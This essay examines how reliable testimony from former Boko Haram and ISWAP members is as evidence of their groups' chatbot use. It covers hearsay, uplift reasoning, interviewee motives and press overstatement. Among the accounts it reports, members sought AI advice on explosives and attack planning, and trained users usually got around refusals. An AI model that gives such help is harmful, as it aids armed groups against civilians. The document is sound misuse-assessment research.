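# How much weight testimony from armed group members should carry in AI misuse assessments

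## What counts as armed group testimony, and what is it asked to prove about AI?

Armed group testimony is what a current or former member of a non-state armed group tells a researcher, journalist, interrogator or court. A non-state armed group is an organisation that uses force without belonging to any state's forces, such as an insurgency or a terrorist organisation. Relying on this testimony extends the ordinary practice of learning from what others tell us, which is how nearly everyone knows their own date of birth.

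These accounts now also inform AI misuse assessments, in which companies, governments or researchers judge whether and how people use AI to cause harm, and with what effect. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, published a report in which 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram and its offshoot, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), described their groups' use of chatbots. Their accounts have become a central piece of public evidence on the subject. How much such accounts can prove depends on who is speaking, who is listening and what the speaker claims.

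### Speakers and listeners

An active member still answers to the group. When one talks to a journalist or researcher, either commanders have approved the conversation or the member is taking a serious risk. Members who have approval are likely to stay close to the group's official position, while those speaking without it have good reason to be vague about names, places and methods. The advantage of active members is that their information is current.

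A defector is a member who left the group by choice, often into a government programme. Defectors can speak against the group more freely, but the first person to question them is often an official with some say over what happens to them next. By the time a researcher arrives, a defector may have given the same account several times and learned which parts interest people. A defector's knowledge also stops when they leave. According to ADF Magazine, Juelich's interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. AI has changed a lot in the two years since, so their accounts describe older tools than the ones fighters can use today.

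A detainee is a member held by a state or rival force at the time of questioning. Interrogators want information they can act on, and they control the detainee's living conditions. Gelles, McFadden and colleagues (2006), in guidance on questioning Middle Eastern Arab detainees with possible links to al-Qaeda, argued that building a relationship generally produces more reliable information than aggression does. Schuurman and Eijkman (2013) pointed out in *Moving Terrorism Research Forward* that police and prosecutors assemble their files to support a criminal charge, so the files are generally reliable but not neutral. An investigator may never ask about a suspect's use of AI if it adds nothing to the charge. In court, a defendant speaks to avoid conviction and a cooperating witness may hope for a lighter sentence, but an opposing lawyer can usually question the witness in public.

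Former fighters in reintegration programmes sometimes return to live among people their group attacked. *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin* (2025), from the German research institute bicc, warned that reintegration measures imposed from outside put lives at risk, and noted that armed groups still frequently attack some of the communities concerned. A former fighter there has to think about what the neighbours might hear as well as what the researcher writes down. Former members also describe the past from their present point of view. In *Interviewing activists and terrorists* (2024), Ajil quotes a man in Switzerland who, while describing the injustice that had once moved him, kept interrupting himself to add that he had been mistaken and that the videos he had watched were propaganda. Ajil reads the account as reworked and self-censored. The man may sincerely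 hold his current view, which makes it harder to establish what he thought then.

These descriptions apply to a person's situation when they speak, and one person can pass through all of them. A fighter might talk to a reporter in the bush, an interrogator after capture and an academic after release. The three accounts may differ even if what the fighter knows has not changed.

Journalists tend to have less time than researchers and more need of a quotable line, while researchers can return to the people they interview. In the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich credits her access to almost a decade of work on the case and the trust built up over that time. But researchers usually have to promise secrecy to get access. Anne Speckhard, who interviews extremists for the research centre ICSVE, reaches most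 of them through guides and earlier interviewees, and she never records a real name or address. This protects the speaker, but it also makes it hard for a second researcher who doubts the account to find the person and ask again.

### Why interviews were scarce, and why they matter here

For decades, terrorism researchers drew mostly on one another's work. Andrew Silke, a British scholar, reviewed the research published in the field's two leading journals between 1995 and 1999 and found that over 80% of it relied solely on secondary sources such as books, articles and news reports, while only 10% used interviews.

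Bart Schuurman, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, later repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016* (2018), examining all 3,442 articles that nine terrorism journals published in those ten years. After he excluded book reviews, editorials and similar items, 2,552 research pieces remained. Of these, 53.8% used some primary data, meaning information from someone who observed or took part in what was being studied. That share rose from 48.1% in 2007 to 59.5% in 2016. Across the ten years, 15.8% of the research pieces combined interviews with a literature review, and another 2.3% combined interviews with terrorists' own speeches and writings.

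The improvement is real, but the threshold for counting it was low. Schuurman counted a ten-minute telephone call the same as years of fieldwork, because grading the quality of the data would have meant relying on his own judgement. Interviews with officials or relatives also counted. He acknowledged that the results would have been very different had he admitted only first-hand information about terrorists. In *Reflections and recommendations for conducting interviews with (violent) extremist prisoners*, De Pelecijn, Decoene and Hardyns (2021) still called the proportion of studies that draw on interviews with extremists relatively low.

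The reasons are mostly practical. Armed groups are secretive and sometimes dangerous to approach, and many former members do not want to talk. When Schuurman and Eijkman studied the Hofstadgroup, a Dutch jihadist network, most of the people they approached declined, often because they did not want to revisit a hard time in their lives. Those who agreed to a first meeting often did so only after months of calls and emails, and some then withdrew.

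When interviews are hard to get, editors and readers tend to hold them to lower standards. Harris, Simi and Ligon (2016), in *Reporting Practices of Journal Articles that Include Interviews with Extremists*, gathered 48 journal articles that drew on an interview with at least one current or former extremist, defined broadly enough to include cult members. After merging articles that reused a sample, they had 41 studies. In 16 of these (39%), the researchers offered little or no other evidence to support what interviewees had told them, while in 18 they offered a good deal. Seven of the 41 studies did not include the number of people interviewed. Harris and colleagues left out several more articles because they could not tell from the text whether the researchers had spoken to extremists at all.

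Outsiders have especially little other evidence about how armed groups use AI. Bombings leave debris and groups publish their propaganda, but a question typed into a chatbot leaves no public trace. The company that runs the chatbot may hold provider logs (records of accounts, prompts and responses), but outsiders rarely see them, and a model running on a group's own laptop sends nothing to any company. Assessors who work from public material therefore see propaganda first. In June 2025 GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described AI use by African terrorist groups as emerging and unsophisticated, and its example from ISWAP was the editing of videos and written messages. If Juelich's interviewees are right, ISWAP members had been using chatbots for operational advice before that assessment appeared. The discrepancy could mean either that published material misses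 what groups keep private or that the interviewees overstated the group's AI use.

Without insiders, though, assessors often have to guess. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes the complaint that speculative worst cases, rather than demonstrated use, often shape claims about AI and terrorism. A member who was present can at least describe what the group did with AI.

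### Four kinds of claim

Statements about armed groups and AI tend to run together several claims that need different evidence.

**AI was used.** A former member of a media team might say, "I watched a colleague use a chatbot to translate a sermon." Witnesses can know this kind of claim best because it concerns something they saw or did. They may still misremember the year, or not know whether the program on the phone was a chatbot, a search engine or a translation tool. These are ordinary errors, and a patient interviewer can reduce them by asking what was on the screen and who was holding the phone.

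**Its use was organised.** A member might say, "Our commander picked two men to handle questions for the chatbot, and the rest of us sent requests to them." Organisation means roles, rules, money or training, and each member sees the portion that touches their own job. Someone who taught a course can testify that it took place, and a fighter who attended can describe one session, but neither can say from experience that the camps across the border ran the same course. According to ADF Magazine, Juelich found that AI use is "institutionalized through specialized units and internal training". Her interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, which helps because they would see more of any such arrangement than a guard would. But even their knowledge is limited, since groups that fear infiltration tend to keep units ignorant of one another's work.

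**It improved results.** For example: "We won more often once we had AI." What matters for this claim is uplift, the improvement AI gives a group over what it could have done with its other means. Write *A* for the result with AI and *B* for the result the same group would have had at the same time without it. Uplift is *A* − *B*. The witness saw *A*. Nobody saw *B*, because it did not happen. What a witness can usually offer instead is a memory of *C*, how things went before the group had AI. The comparison a speaker has in mind is then

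*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*),

and the last term is everything else that changed in the meantime: experience, captured equipment, a weaker enemy. Take an invented case in which a group succeeds in three raids out of ten one year and five out of ten the next, after it starts using a chatbot. If experience alone would have brought four successes, the fighters remember a gain of two and AI accounts for one.

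A real account shows the difficulty. In Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, a former ISWAP member recalls that, after early setbacks, the group learned from analysis done with AI to send smaller and better-coordinated units into battle. The analysis may have taught them this, but commanders can also learn from setbacks not to mass their fighters, as armed groups did long before chatbots existed. Testimony can still provide partial and indirect evidence about *B*. Someone who did the same technical task both with and without AI can say how long each way took, and whom the group would otherwise have asked.

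**Testimony may be used to show that AI use is widespread.** A speaker might say, "All the groups are doing this now." Hardly any member could know this, because most know only their own unit, some neighbouring ones and a good deal of rumour. Interviewing more members helps less than one might expect, because researchers do not choose them at random. Suppose one fighter in ten has used AI, and a researcher asks a broker, a local person who finds and vouches for interviewees, to introduce people who know about it. Every interviewee may then truthfully report AI use, while the researcher learns nothing about the other nine in ten. Khalil (2019), in *A Guide to Interviewing Terrorists and Violent Extremists*, lists inferences that the sample does not support among the recurring faults of such studies, along with accepting answers at face value. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major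 AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich says that assessors have "significantly underestimated" the adoption of AI by terrorist groups. The interviews, with 27 former members of the Nigerian movement Boko Haram and its offshoot ISWAP, bear directly on that claim for those two groups, but for terrorist groups in general they can show little more than that it could be true.

### Sincerity, position and truth

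For any claim, a listener has to ask whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker was in a position to know, and whether the claim is true. People tend to merge these questions into a single impression of whether a witness is "credible", and that impression usually follows sincerity because that is what they can sense in person.

Yet a sincere speaker can be wrong. To give his fighters confidence, a commander might tell them that a chatbot drew up the next day's plan. A fighter who later repeats this to a researcher is being honest, even if the commander made the plan himself. Conversely, a defector who invents a story about AI training to please an official may happen to describe something that was going on in another camp. Years of trust-building, of the kind Juelich describes, give a speaker more reason to be candid but no knowledge of meetings he or she did not attend.

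Whether speakers are in a position to know what they describe depends partly on whether their account is hearsay, meaning something they learned from others and did not witness. Speakers rarely label hearsay, and the word "we" can hide it. "We used AI to plan the raid" could come from the person who typed the question or from someone who heard about it a month later. The same person can also give both first-hand testimony and hearsay. Schuurman notes that terrorists' relatives are a primary source on their own experiences and a secondary one on matters they never saw. Likewise, a technical specialist can, in a single answer, describe a chatbot session they witnessed and repeat rumours about other units.

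A listener has to look outside the interview to judge whether testimony is true. Triangulation means checking a claim against sources of a different kind or origin, such as comparing a fighter's account with a seized phone or a court record. If the check succeeds, it provides corroboration, which is support from a source that does not depend on the first one. Independence is the most important part of this definition. If two fighters both heard the commander's story about the chatbot, they are repeating a single source, and their agreement shows only that the commander told the story.

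The same caution applies to published accounts. Schuurman and Eijkman repeat a description of terrorism research as a "closed and circular research system", in which authors cite one another's books and articles with little first-hand evidence behind them. Interviews were supposed to supply that evidence, and they can, but publications can also repeat the findings of a single set of interviews. HSToday, ADF Magazine and Vision of Humanity all carried Juelich's findings, so an assessor who cites all three is relying on the same former members each time.

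## What have former Boko Haram members said about AI, and how were they interviewed?

Antonia Juelich's report, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, takes its title from a former commander's remark. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, where Juelich is International Security Lead, published it on 10 July 2026. She studied both factions of the Boko Haram movement, ISWAP (the Islamic State affiliate) and its rival Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced some 3.1 million, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, ASIS International's summary of the report for security professionals.

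### How Juelich conducted the interviews

HSToday, which published the most detailed press summary, reports 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. If Juelich met each of them at least once, the other 30 interviews were repeat meetings, which let a researcher ask an earlier question again or follow up a vague answer. An account that stays the same across meetings is less likely to be improvised, but it may still be wrong, because people also repeat mistaken beliefs and rehearsed stories consistently. HSToday does not report which members were interviewed more than once, so a handful of commanders could have supplied much of the material.

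Before she asked about AI, Juelich had studied Boko Haram's insurgency for her Edinburgh doctorate, *Turbulence and Stability* (Juelich, 2024), which examined why some civilians become embedded in militant organisations. That background helps an interviewer notice answers that do not fit the group's chain of command, but it is less help in judging claims about what a chatbot did.

Mohammed (2026), in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, describes the report as based "primarily" on the interviews, which implies that Juelich also used other material. HSToday's summary omits how she recruited the 27, how many belonged to each faction, what language they spoke, whether an interpreter took part, how she obtained consent, whether she paid anyone, and which accounts she checked against another kind of source. These details affect how far to trust the accounts,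 particularly in Nigeria, where custody and brokers can influence who speaks and what they say.

Press reports also use different terms for the interviewees. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* refers to defectors, while CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, an extract from The New Humanitarian, quotes a "recently demobilized ex-combatant". Former members include both people who slipped away at night and people who surrendered under fire, but only those who slipped away clearly left by choice.

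Published accounts disagree on when the interviews took place. The New York Times and Chow's *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (2026) report that Juelich conducted them over the year before publication. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24, in an extract republished by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, places the most recent in mid-2025.

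Most likely, some writers confused the date of the interviews with the period the interviewees described. AFP interviewed Juelich, and its article, published by eNCA as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, separates the two. It reports that the study covered AI use from 2023 through 2024, and that one militant could speak about use as late as 2025. Chow gives mid-2025 as the latest date of AI use, the same date France 24 gave for the last interview. If so, Juelich conducted the interviews in 2025 and 2026, and they mostly concern events one to three years earlier.

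The dates also show which claims rest on very few people. HSToday reports that foreign operatives held repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. If only one interviewee could speak about 2025, the claim about that year probably depends on that person's testimony.

### What members asked chatbots

Interviewees named six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described consulting the tools before and during operations and in reviews afterwards, on subjects including planning, logistics, unfamiliar captured weapons, explosives and the group's own security. The New York Times reports that members moved freely between the tools.

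It is less clear how many of the 27 described this. Enikos' *«Ρώτα το Grok»* (2026), a Greek news report, attributes the list of chatbots to "some" of the interviewees. The Al Jazeera article that appears as Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026) attributes it to "a number of members". Neither phrase shows whether the speakers used the tools themselves.

The quotations help a little in judging whether the speakers had firsthand knowledge. A former ISWAP commander told Juelich that a user could type or speak a question and get a detailed answer, adding, "We used it a lot." The commander seems to have at least seen the tool in use. Another former member said that whenever something was unclear, "they would ask the AI." The word "they" implies that the speaker was not one of the people asking. This person might have watched it happen every day or might have heard about it from others.

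Juelich told Al Jazeera that roughly 10 of the 27 interviewees had discussed explosives. Skai.gr's *ISIS και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, specifies that they discussed the use of AI in connection with explosive devices, including efforts to improve them. The figure counts people who raised or answered questions on the topic, so it could represent ten bomb-makers who had each consulted a chatbot, or two bomb-makers and eight fighters who had heard about their work. The other 17 did not necessarily deny that AI was used this way, since some may never have had any contact with bomb-making.

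Skai.gr adds that much of the information the groups obtained already existed in manuals or online. Juelich told AFP that chatbots differ from earlier sources because they give step-by-step instructions and let people ask specific questions. Interviewees described explaining their situation, trying the advice and returning with a new question when something went wrong. Al Jazeera reports that bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them as they worked. This detail is more useful than a general statement that the group "used AI" because a bomb-maker could describe the habit first-hand, and an interviewer could ask whose laptop it was and what happened when the battery ran out.

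One former ISWAP commander claimed, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on." HSToday reports that others said the tools sometimes refused requests about weapons or attack planning, but that trained users could usually get around the refusals. Both accounts could be true if the commander meant that someone always got an answer eventually. Even so, no single member could have followed every question the group asked, and the other accounts are easier to believe because they include failures.

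### Trainers, units and restricted access

One former commander in the study described a training session in territory that ISWAP controlled. "The white guys came and taught us," he said. He recalled senior people gathering in a room while the visitors used a projector. According to Chow, the commander first saw the logo of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, there. HSToday reports that around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session.

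AFP attributes the projector quotation to a former ISWAP militant, while Chow and Al Jazeera attribute their versions of the scene to a former commander. All three are probably describing the same person. HSToday, however, reports that more than one former ISWAP member described repeated sessions, without giving a number.

Attendees could see strangers teaching a class with a laptop and a projector, but not who employed them. They could have learned that from the trainers' introduction, a commander or camp gossip. Chow accordingly writes that the trainers were "likely" part of the Islamic State network, whereas ASIS International states without qualification that the group's operatives delivered the training. Al Jazeera reports that interviewees repeatedly named the wider Islamic State movement as the source. If they all heard the same introductions, their agreement would be little stronger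 as evidence than one person's account.

Former JAS members said that they too received AI training, but through different jihadist contacts. Their accounts are more useful as evidence because the factions are rivals, so a story that ISWAP's leaders told their own fighters is less likely to explain them. Both groups could still have picked up the same rumour, since fighters take an interest in what their rivals have.

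Former members also said that both factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line. According to HSToday, the units asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained them. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions, with help from contacts outside Nigeria. CounterVortex's extract describes the staff as trusted people from senior operational and technical posts, such as engineers and weapons specialists.

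Former commanders seem to have described units of between five and 23 people, though the highest figure rests on one person's account. ASIS International gives a range of five to 20, citing Juelich's interviews with former commanders. Al Jazeera reports that one former JAS commander described a unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room. The simplest explanation is that units usually had five to 20 people and this commander knew a larger one. The figure of 23 could be exact if the commander ran the unit, but would be an estimate if they only visited it. The press reports do not give the number of units, so they can't be used to calculate how many people in either faction worked with AI.

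Most fighters could not use the tools themselves. HSToday reports that lower-ranking members passed questions up to commanders or unit staff, who asked the chatbots and sent the answers back down. HSToday attributes this to former members generally. A mid-level commander is well placed to know about such a rule because they probably enforced it.

The restriction affects how to judge everything else the interviewees said. When a few members operate the chatbot and many receive its advice, most know AI only through what their superiors pass down, so their reports about the chatbot itself are hearsay. Restricted access also weakens testimony that a group did not use AI. An ordinary defector who says he never saw anyone use it could have belonged to a group that had no AI or to one that kept it from people like him. It would be more useful to ask low-ranking defectors whether they ever sent a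 question up the chain and received an answer.

Juelich calls the whole arrangement "institutionalised". HSToday explains that people, devices, payments and access rules are now in place around the tools, which would let the practice outlast any one member. The evidence of organisation is fairly strong, because commanders and specialists would handle several of these elements themselves. The evidence of permanence is weaker, because a unit that depended on foreign trainers and paid accounts could have collapsed after 2024 without these interviewees knowing.

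### Reported gains

HSToday reports that former members repeatedly described practical benefits from AI, including stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but it does not give a count. Three of the accounts are detailed enough to examine.

In the first account, an ISWAP attack on a military base failed because a defensive trench stopped the motorcycles. According to a former member, the fighters had seen motorcycles jump in a film and asked AI how to do it. They practised repeatedly, and he said that "the next time we attacked, we could jump". He knew about the first failure and the later success, and as one of the riders he might also have known about the practice. But the fighters got the idea from the film and developed the skill through practice. Without a chatbot, they might still have learned to jump a few weeks later and with more injuries, in which case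 the uplift would be the time saved and the injuries avoided. His account does not show that the second attack depended on AI.

The second story is that ISWAP learned to send fewer fighters. In HSToday's version, the group sent 200 men, lost 60 and learned "with the help of AI" that 20 was sometimes enough. To separate AI's influence from that of the losses, an interviewer would need to ask who first suggested smaller units, and when.

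The third concerns bombs. AFP identifies the speaker as a former JAS commander. In HSToday's longer quotation, he says that explosions had been weaker until "they studied it", and then that AI "told us" what to change. The shift from "they" to "us" may mean that he saw larger explosions and heard the explanation from his technicians. If Juelich interviewed him through an interpreter, though, the pronouns may not be his own.

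Other remarks are opinions about AI in general. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter said. This plausibly explains why bomb-makers would value advice, but it does not describe any particular mistake that AI prevented. To test it, an assessor would want to hear about times when the advice was wrong. Enikos cautions that the accounts do not establish that every answer was accurate or that every attempt to use one succeeded. Juelich discussed problems that terrorist groups have had with AI, among other subjects, with two American academics in a September podcast, *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026).

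### The study's stated limits

According to HSToday, Juelich's study did not measure exactly how much AI improved the group's capabilities or assess whether the methods members described would work against the latest safeguards, and she did not claim that AI made possible attacks that could not otherwise have happened.

The first two limits restrict what anyone can say about uplift. ASIS International nonetheless concludes that the findings "indicate an uplift in threat actors' capabilities". It defines uplift as an improvement in capabilities or outcomes without significantly more resources. On that definition, a group's improvement after adopting AI may count as uplift even if experience explains it. A stricter definition compares the group's performance with what it could have done by other means, and the interviews do not show whether AI provided uplift in that sense.

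ASIS International also quotes the report's claim that parallel improvements had enabled complex operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone", with coordinated drone attacks at several sites as the example. The claim compares several AI-assisted improvements with one, so it does not strictly contradict the second limit, but it comes close by crediting the improvements with enabling an attack. A former drone operator could describe what each form of help contributed, but only someone with a view of the whole operation could say that it would have failed without the combination.

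The third limit is the age of the accounts. The New York Times reports that the methods interviewees described generally date from no later than the end of 2024, and AFP notes that safeguards may have changed since. Juelich told Chow that the findings describe "very much a current national security problem", partly because the models are growing more powerful. Her point about the group's lasting organisation also supports that claim, but the testimony mostly doesn't cover the period after 2024.

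HSToday also reports that the group's use of AI remains conventional, although some former members were open to weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Some of what members asked for, such as how to jump a motorcycle, was general information with many innocent uses, and the companies made a similar point.

The interviews support only an inference about whether AI use is widespread outside Boko Haram. ASIS International quotes the report's reasoning that Islamic State spreads technical skills across its provinces, so "similar training has likely reached other affiliates". This is reasonable if the trainers came from Islamic State, and if Islamic State treats its other affiliates as it treated ISWAP. Juelich told AFP that AI adoption "by terrorist groups" had been faster and more extensive than expected. HSToday lists how far the practice has spread, and which groups have had training,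 among the remaining questions for governments.

### Responses from companies and researchers

Juelich briefed Anthropic and Google before publication. Google spokesman Karl Ryan told The New York Times that the company's technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". He added that Google's policies prohibit using Gemini to cause real-world harm.

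This concerns Juelich's central argument, that chatbots give answers fitted to the user's particular problem. If the answers were vague, they would add little to a manual. But Ryan's wording leaves unclear which responses the experts examined. A former fighter's memory of an answer is likely to be shorter and less exact than the answer itself, so an expert who read only the recollection could find it harmless when the original was not. A fighter who admired the technology might also remember ordinary advice as brilliant. Google's statement covers only Gemini, one of six tools, and does not deny that members used it. A search of provider logs would address whether they did more directly than a review of how useful the answers were.

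AI companies told The New York Times that newer models are more powerful but have stronger safety measures. The interviews cannot be used to check this claim because they concern older models. Other researchers have tested recent models with requests based on terrorism cases, which is the right kind of evidence.

Graig Klein, a specialist in international terrorism at Leiden University who has studied jihadist groups' use of AI, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. His agreement makes it less likely that the overall picture is invented, but it is weaker evidence for particular episodes such as the projector session. It adds more weight if his evidence came from different people and a different kind of source. France 24 notes that researchers had previously relied mostly on traces that groups left on forums and Telegram, a messaging service.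 If Klein did the same, his research and the interviews would be fairly independent.

CSIS published its own assessment of AI and terrorism on the same day as Juelich's. It expects extremists to use widely available tools opportunistically, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". That forecast concerns effects, while Juelich's strongest statements concern how fast and how systematically groups have adopted the tools. Both could be true, since a group can adopt a technology quickly and improve only gradually. Juelich's interviews differ more clearly from what analysts told The New York Times, which is that terrorist organisations usually adopt technology cautiously and selectively. Her interviewees described enthusiasm, paid subscriptions and classes. Restricting access to trusted staff could itself be a form of caution, though, so this difference may be smaller than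 it seems.

### Where headlines went further

Mohammed's headline in a Nigerian newspaper ends with the word "Report", which at least signals that the claims are someone else's. Others dropped that caution. ThreatCluster's *Boko Haram's Use of AI Chatbots for Terrorism Confirmed by Cambridge Study* (2026) presented the interviews as confirmation. A study that consists mainly of testimony can make a claim more probable but cannot confirm it by itself.

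Several headlines described the group too broadly. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* extended findings about one movement to terrorist groups in general. Vision of Humanity also generalised the findings and described the 27 former members as "dozens". Al Jazeera's headline refers to "ISIL", another name for Islamic State. This is partly justified because ISWAP belongs to the Islamic State network and the article also covers a forum for Islamic State supporters. But JAS is ISWAP's rival, and its members' accounts do not concern Islamic State fighters.

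Sood (2026) used the present tense in the headline of *AI has already fallen into the wrong hands* ("they're using it to make bombs"), although the interviewees' knowledge mostly ended in 2024 and only about 10 of them had discussed AI and explosives. War on the Rocks introduced Juelich and Field (2026), *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt*, by saying that Boko Haram and other terrorist groups had adopted advanced AI faster than most governments. Former fighters can say when their own camp began using a chatbot, but they have no way of knowing when government departments did.

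Some of the exaggeration was in the body of the articles. Small Wars Journal concluded that AI was "automating operational planning", although interviewees described people asking questions and commanders deciding what to do with the answers. HSToday reports two separate findings: strong enthusiasm for AI within the group, and openness among some former members to mass-casualty weapons. Chow combined them, writing that terrorists had expressed enthusiasm for using AI to help develop such weapons. An assessor who relied on Chow's sentence would record an ambition that HSToday's summary does not attribute to any interviewee.

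## Why do armed group members exaggerate, play down or flatter, and how often?

People sometimes answer falsely because they expect others to judge or punish them for the truth. Survey researchers call the resulting error sensitivity bias. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that it occurs only when four conditions all hold. The speaker has an audience in mind, such as the interviewer, a relative in the next room, the police or an armed group. The speaker thinks this audience could learn or guess the answer, believes it prefers a particular answer, and expects embarrassment, financial loss or physical harm for giving a different one.

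A former Boko Haram member discussing bombs in a government reintegration programme could easily meet all four conditions. The same person might meet none of them when asked whether a colleague translated sermons with a chatbot, because nobody he fears cares about the answer. A listener therefore has to judge the pressure on each claim separately. That pressure depends on who the speaker believes the audience is, and he can be wrong. A fighter who mistakes a university researcher for an intelligence officer will answer as he would to an officer. Blair and colleagues found that respondents to the Afrobarometer, a series of public opinion surveys in Africa, varied widely in who they thought had commissioned it.

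### Which way each motive pushes

Fear of prosecution leads speakers to play down their own part. They can deny an act or attribute it to someone who will not suffer for it, such as a dead comrade. They can also shift responsibility to AI. A former commander who says that AI "told us" how to make explosions stronger leaves out who asked the question and built the device. Speakers who fear prosecution may therefore under-report their own use of AI while overstating its influence on the group.

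Fear can also lead members to present first-hand knowledge as hearsay. The former member who told Juelich that "they would ask the AI" may have typed some of the questions and preferred not to admit it. An assessor who automatically discounts such accounts could dismiss some of the best-placed witnesses.

Members who hope for amnesty or aid tend to shape their accounts to fit what they think officials reward. If a programme favours people whom the group coerced, they have reason to appear powerless. The anthropologist Mats Utas, who worked with young ex-combatants in Liberia, called this self-presentation "victimcy" and treated it as a tactic that people with few options use to deal with those who have power over them, including aid organisations. Using the tactic does not mean the suffering is invented. Kreft and Schulz cite Utas among critics of sorting people affected by war into either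 victims or agents. For example, someone whom Boko Haram abducted at 15 could be running a technical unit at 22, and might tell an aid worker only about the abduction.

If officials instead want intelligence, defectors benefit from knowing about something unusual, such as AI. But too much technical knowledge could make a defector look dangerous and delay their release. An assessor who does not know what a programme rewards cannot tell whether its participants are more likely to exaggerate or play down what they know.

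The desire for status mostly leads members to exaggerate. Former fighters have often lost rank and income by the time a researcher meets them, and describing a modern, well-organised movement can restore some standing. They may overstate their own seniority, the group's technical skill and the quality of its tools. The commander's claim that there was "nothing we haven't received an answer on" sounds like this kind of pride, although the commander may also have believed it.

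Someone might boast about the group's AI unit out of pride but deny having worked in it out of fear. Their testimony would then contain impressive claims but few first-hand details. Most fighters reportedly received AI advice through their superiors, so honest testimony from an ordinary fighter would look much the same, and this pattern alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Loyalty leads people to withhold names, suppliers and methods still in use. It can also lead them to exaggerate the group's strength, since a movement benefits when its enemies overestimate it. People who want revenge are more willing to give details about those they resent, but less careful about accuracy. A defector with a grudge might say that commanders relied on foreigners and machines because they could not plan a battle themselves. Former JAS members may also not want to admit that their rival, ISWAP, had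 better technology.

A fixed payment for one interview, agreed in advance, gives the speaker little reason to embellish. But a speaker who hopes for a second paid interview, or thinks a dramatic story will bring one, has reason to be interesting and to hold something back. In extreme cases, people have invented their membership of a group. Payment can also improve accuracy, because unpaid interviewees may be mainly people with a cause to promote or time to spare.

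The wish to please an interviewer matters most when the interviewer's interest is obvious, as when a researcher travels to northeast Nigeria to ask about AI. The question "How did AI help your unit?" assumes that it helped, and a polite interviewee will look for an example. "How did your unit learn to get past trenches?" lets the speaker mention the film, the practice, a chatbot or none of them. Press summaries of Juelich's study omit the wording and order of her questions, so readers cannot tell how many interviewees raised AI themselves. The problem is worse for later researchers, because their interviewees may have heard news reports about the July 2026 findings.

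Armed group members have motives both to claim and to deny that their group used AI. More of their motives favour saying that AI improved results. They may say so to shift blame to the machine, out of pride in the group, to earn another interview or to satisfy a curious guest. They may play down the results for secrecy, or because they are in a programme that treats technical skill as a threat.

### Rumours, inventions, denials, evasions and silences

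Interviewers can sometimes notice how people's motives affect what they say. The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii interviewed Rwandans about the 1994 genocide. Both participants and survivors had reasons to guard what they said. In *Shades of truth and lies*, Fujii (2010) argued that such testimony is valuable for its "meta-data" as well as its accuracy. Fujii used this term for the thoughts and feelings that people reveal without always stating them, and identified five kinds, which were rumours, inventions, denials, evasions and silences.

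Rumours, inventions, denials, evasions and silences could all appear in interviews about AI. Camp gossip that foreigners were teaching another faction to use chatbots would be a rumour, but it would at least show what fighters believed about their rivals. An interviewee who describes a training course that never took place is inventing, perhaps because he has guessed what the researcher wants to hear. One who insists that nobody in his unit owned a smartphone may be denying the truth. If he is asked who held the laptop and replies that commanders distrusted phones, he is evading the question. Silences are the hardest to notice. A former technician might talk freely about the classes but never mention who paid for the AI accounts, possibly because that person is still alive and reachable.

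Fujii treats such responses as evidence of the political conditions in which people are speaking now. They can show how safe interviewees feel and what might expose them to reprisals. An assessor of AI misuse, however, needs to know whether the course took place, and an invented course is still false even if the invention reveals something about the speaker's situation. Fujii's categories help the assessor see where pressure may have shaped an account, especially when the interviewer has recorded hesitations and changes of subject, which published quotations usually leave out.

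### Honest error

Speakers with no wish to mislead also get things wrong. Blair and colleagues distinguish sensitivity bias from memory failure, using voter turnout as their example. In 1952, 74% of respondents to a US election survey said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. Some may have been ashamed of not voting. Others may have remembered voting in an earlier election and assumed they had done so again. Reassurance about confidentiality would help only those who were ashamed.

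Someone who consulted chatbots dozens of times in 2024 could sincerely remember one of those consultations as coming before a raid in 2023. An assessor would then credit AI with a raid that took place before the unit had access to it. People probably remember dramatic events better than their dates, and a change in tactics does not have a single date.

Retelling adds another kind of error, because fighters tend to keep the surprising parts each time they tell the story of a victory. After ten retellings, the account of the motorcycle jump could easily lose the film and the practice and become a story about AI alone. Someone who has heard it often may say "we asked the AI" without meaning to deceive, because members see the victory as the whole group's.

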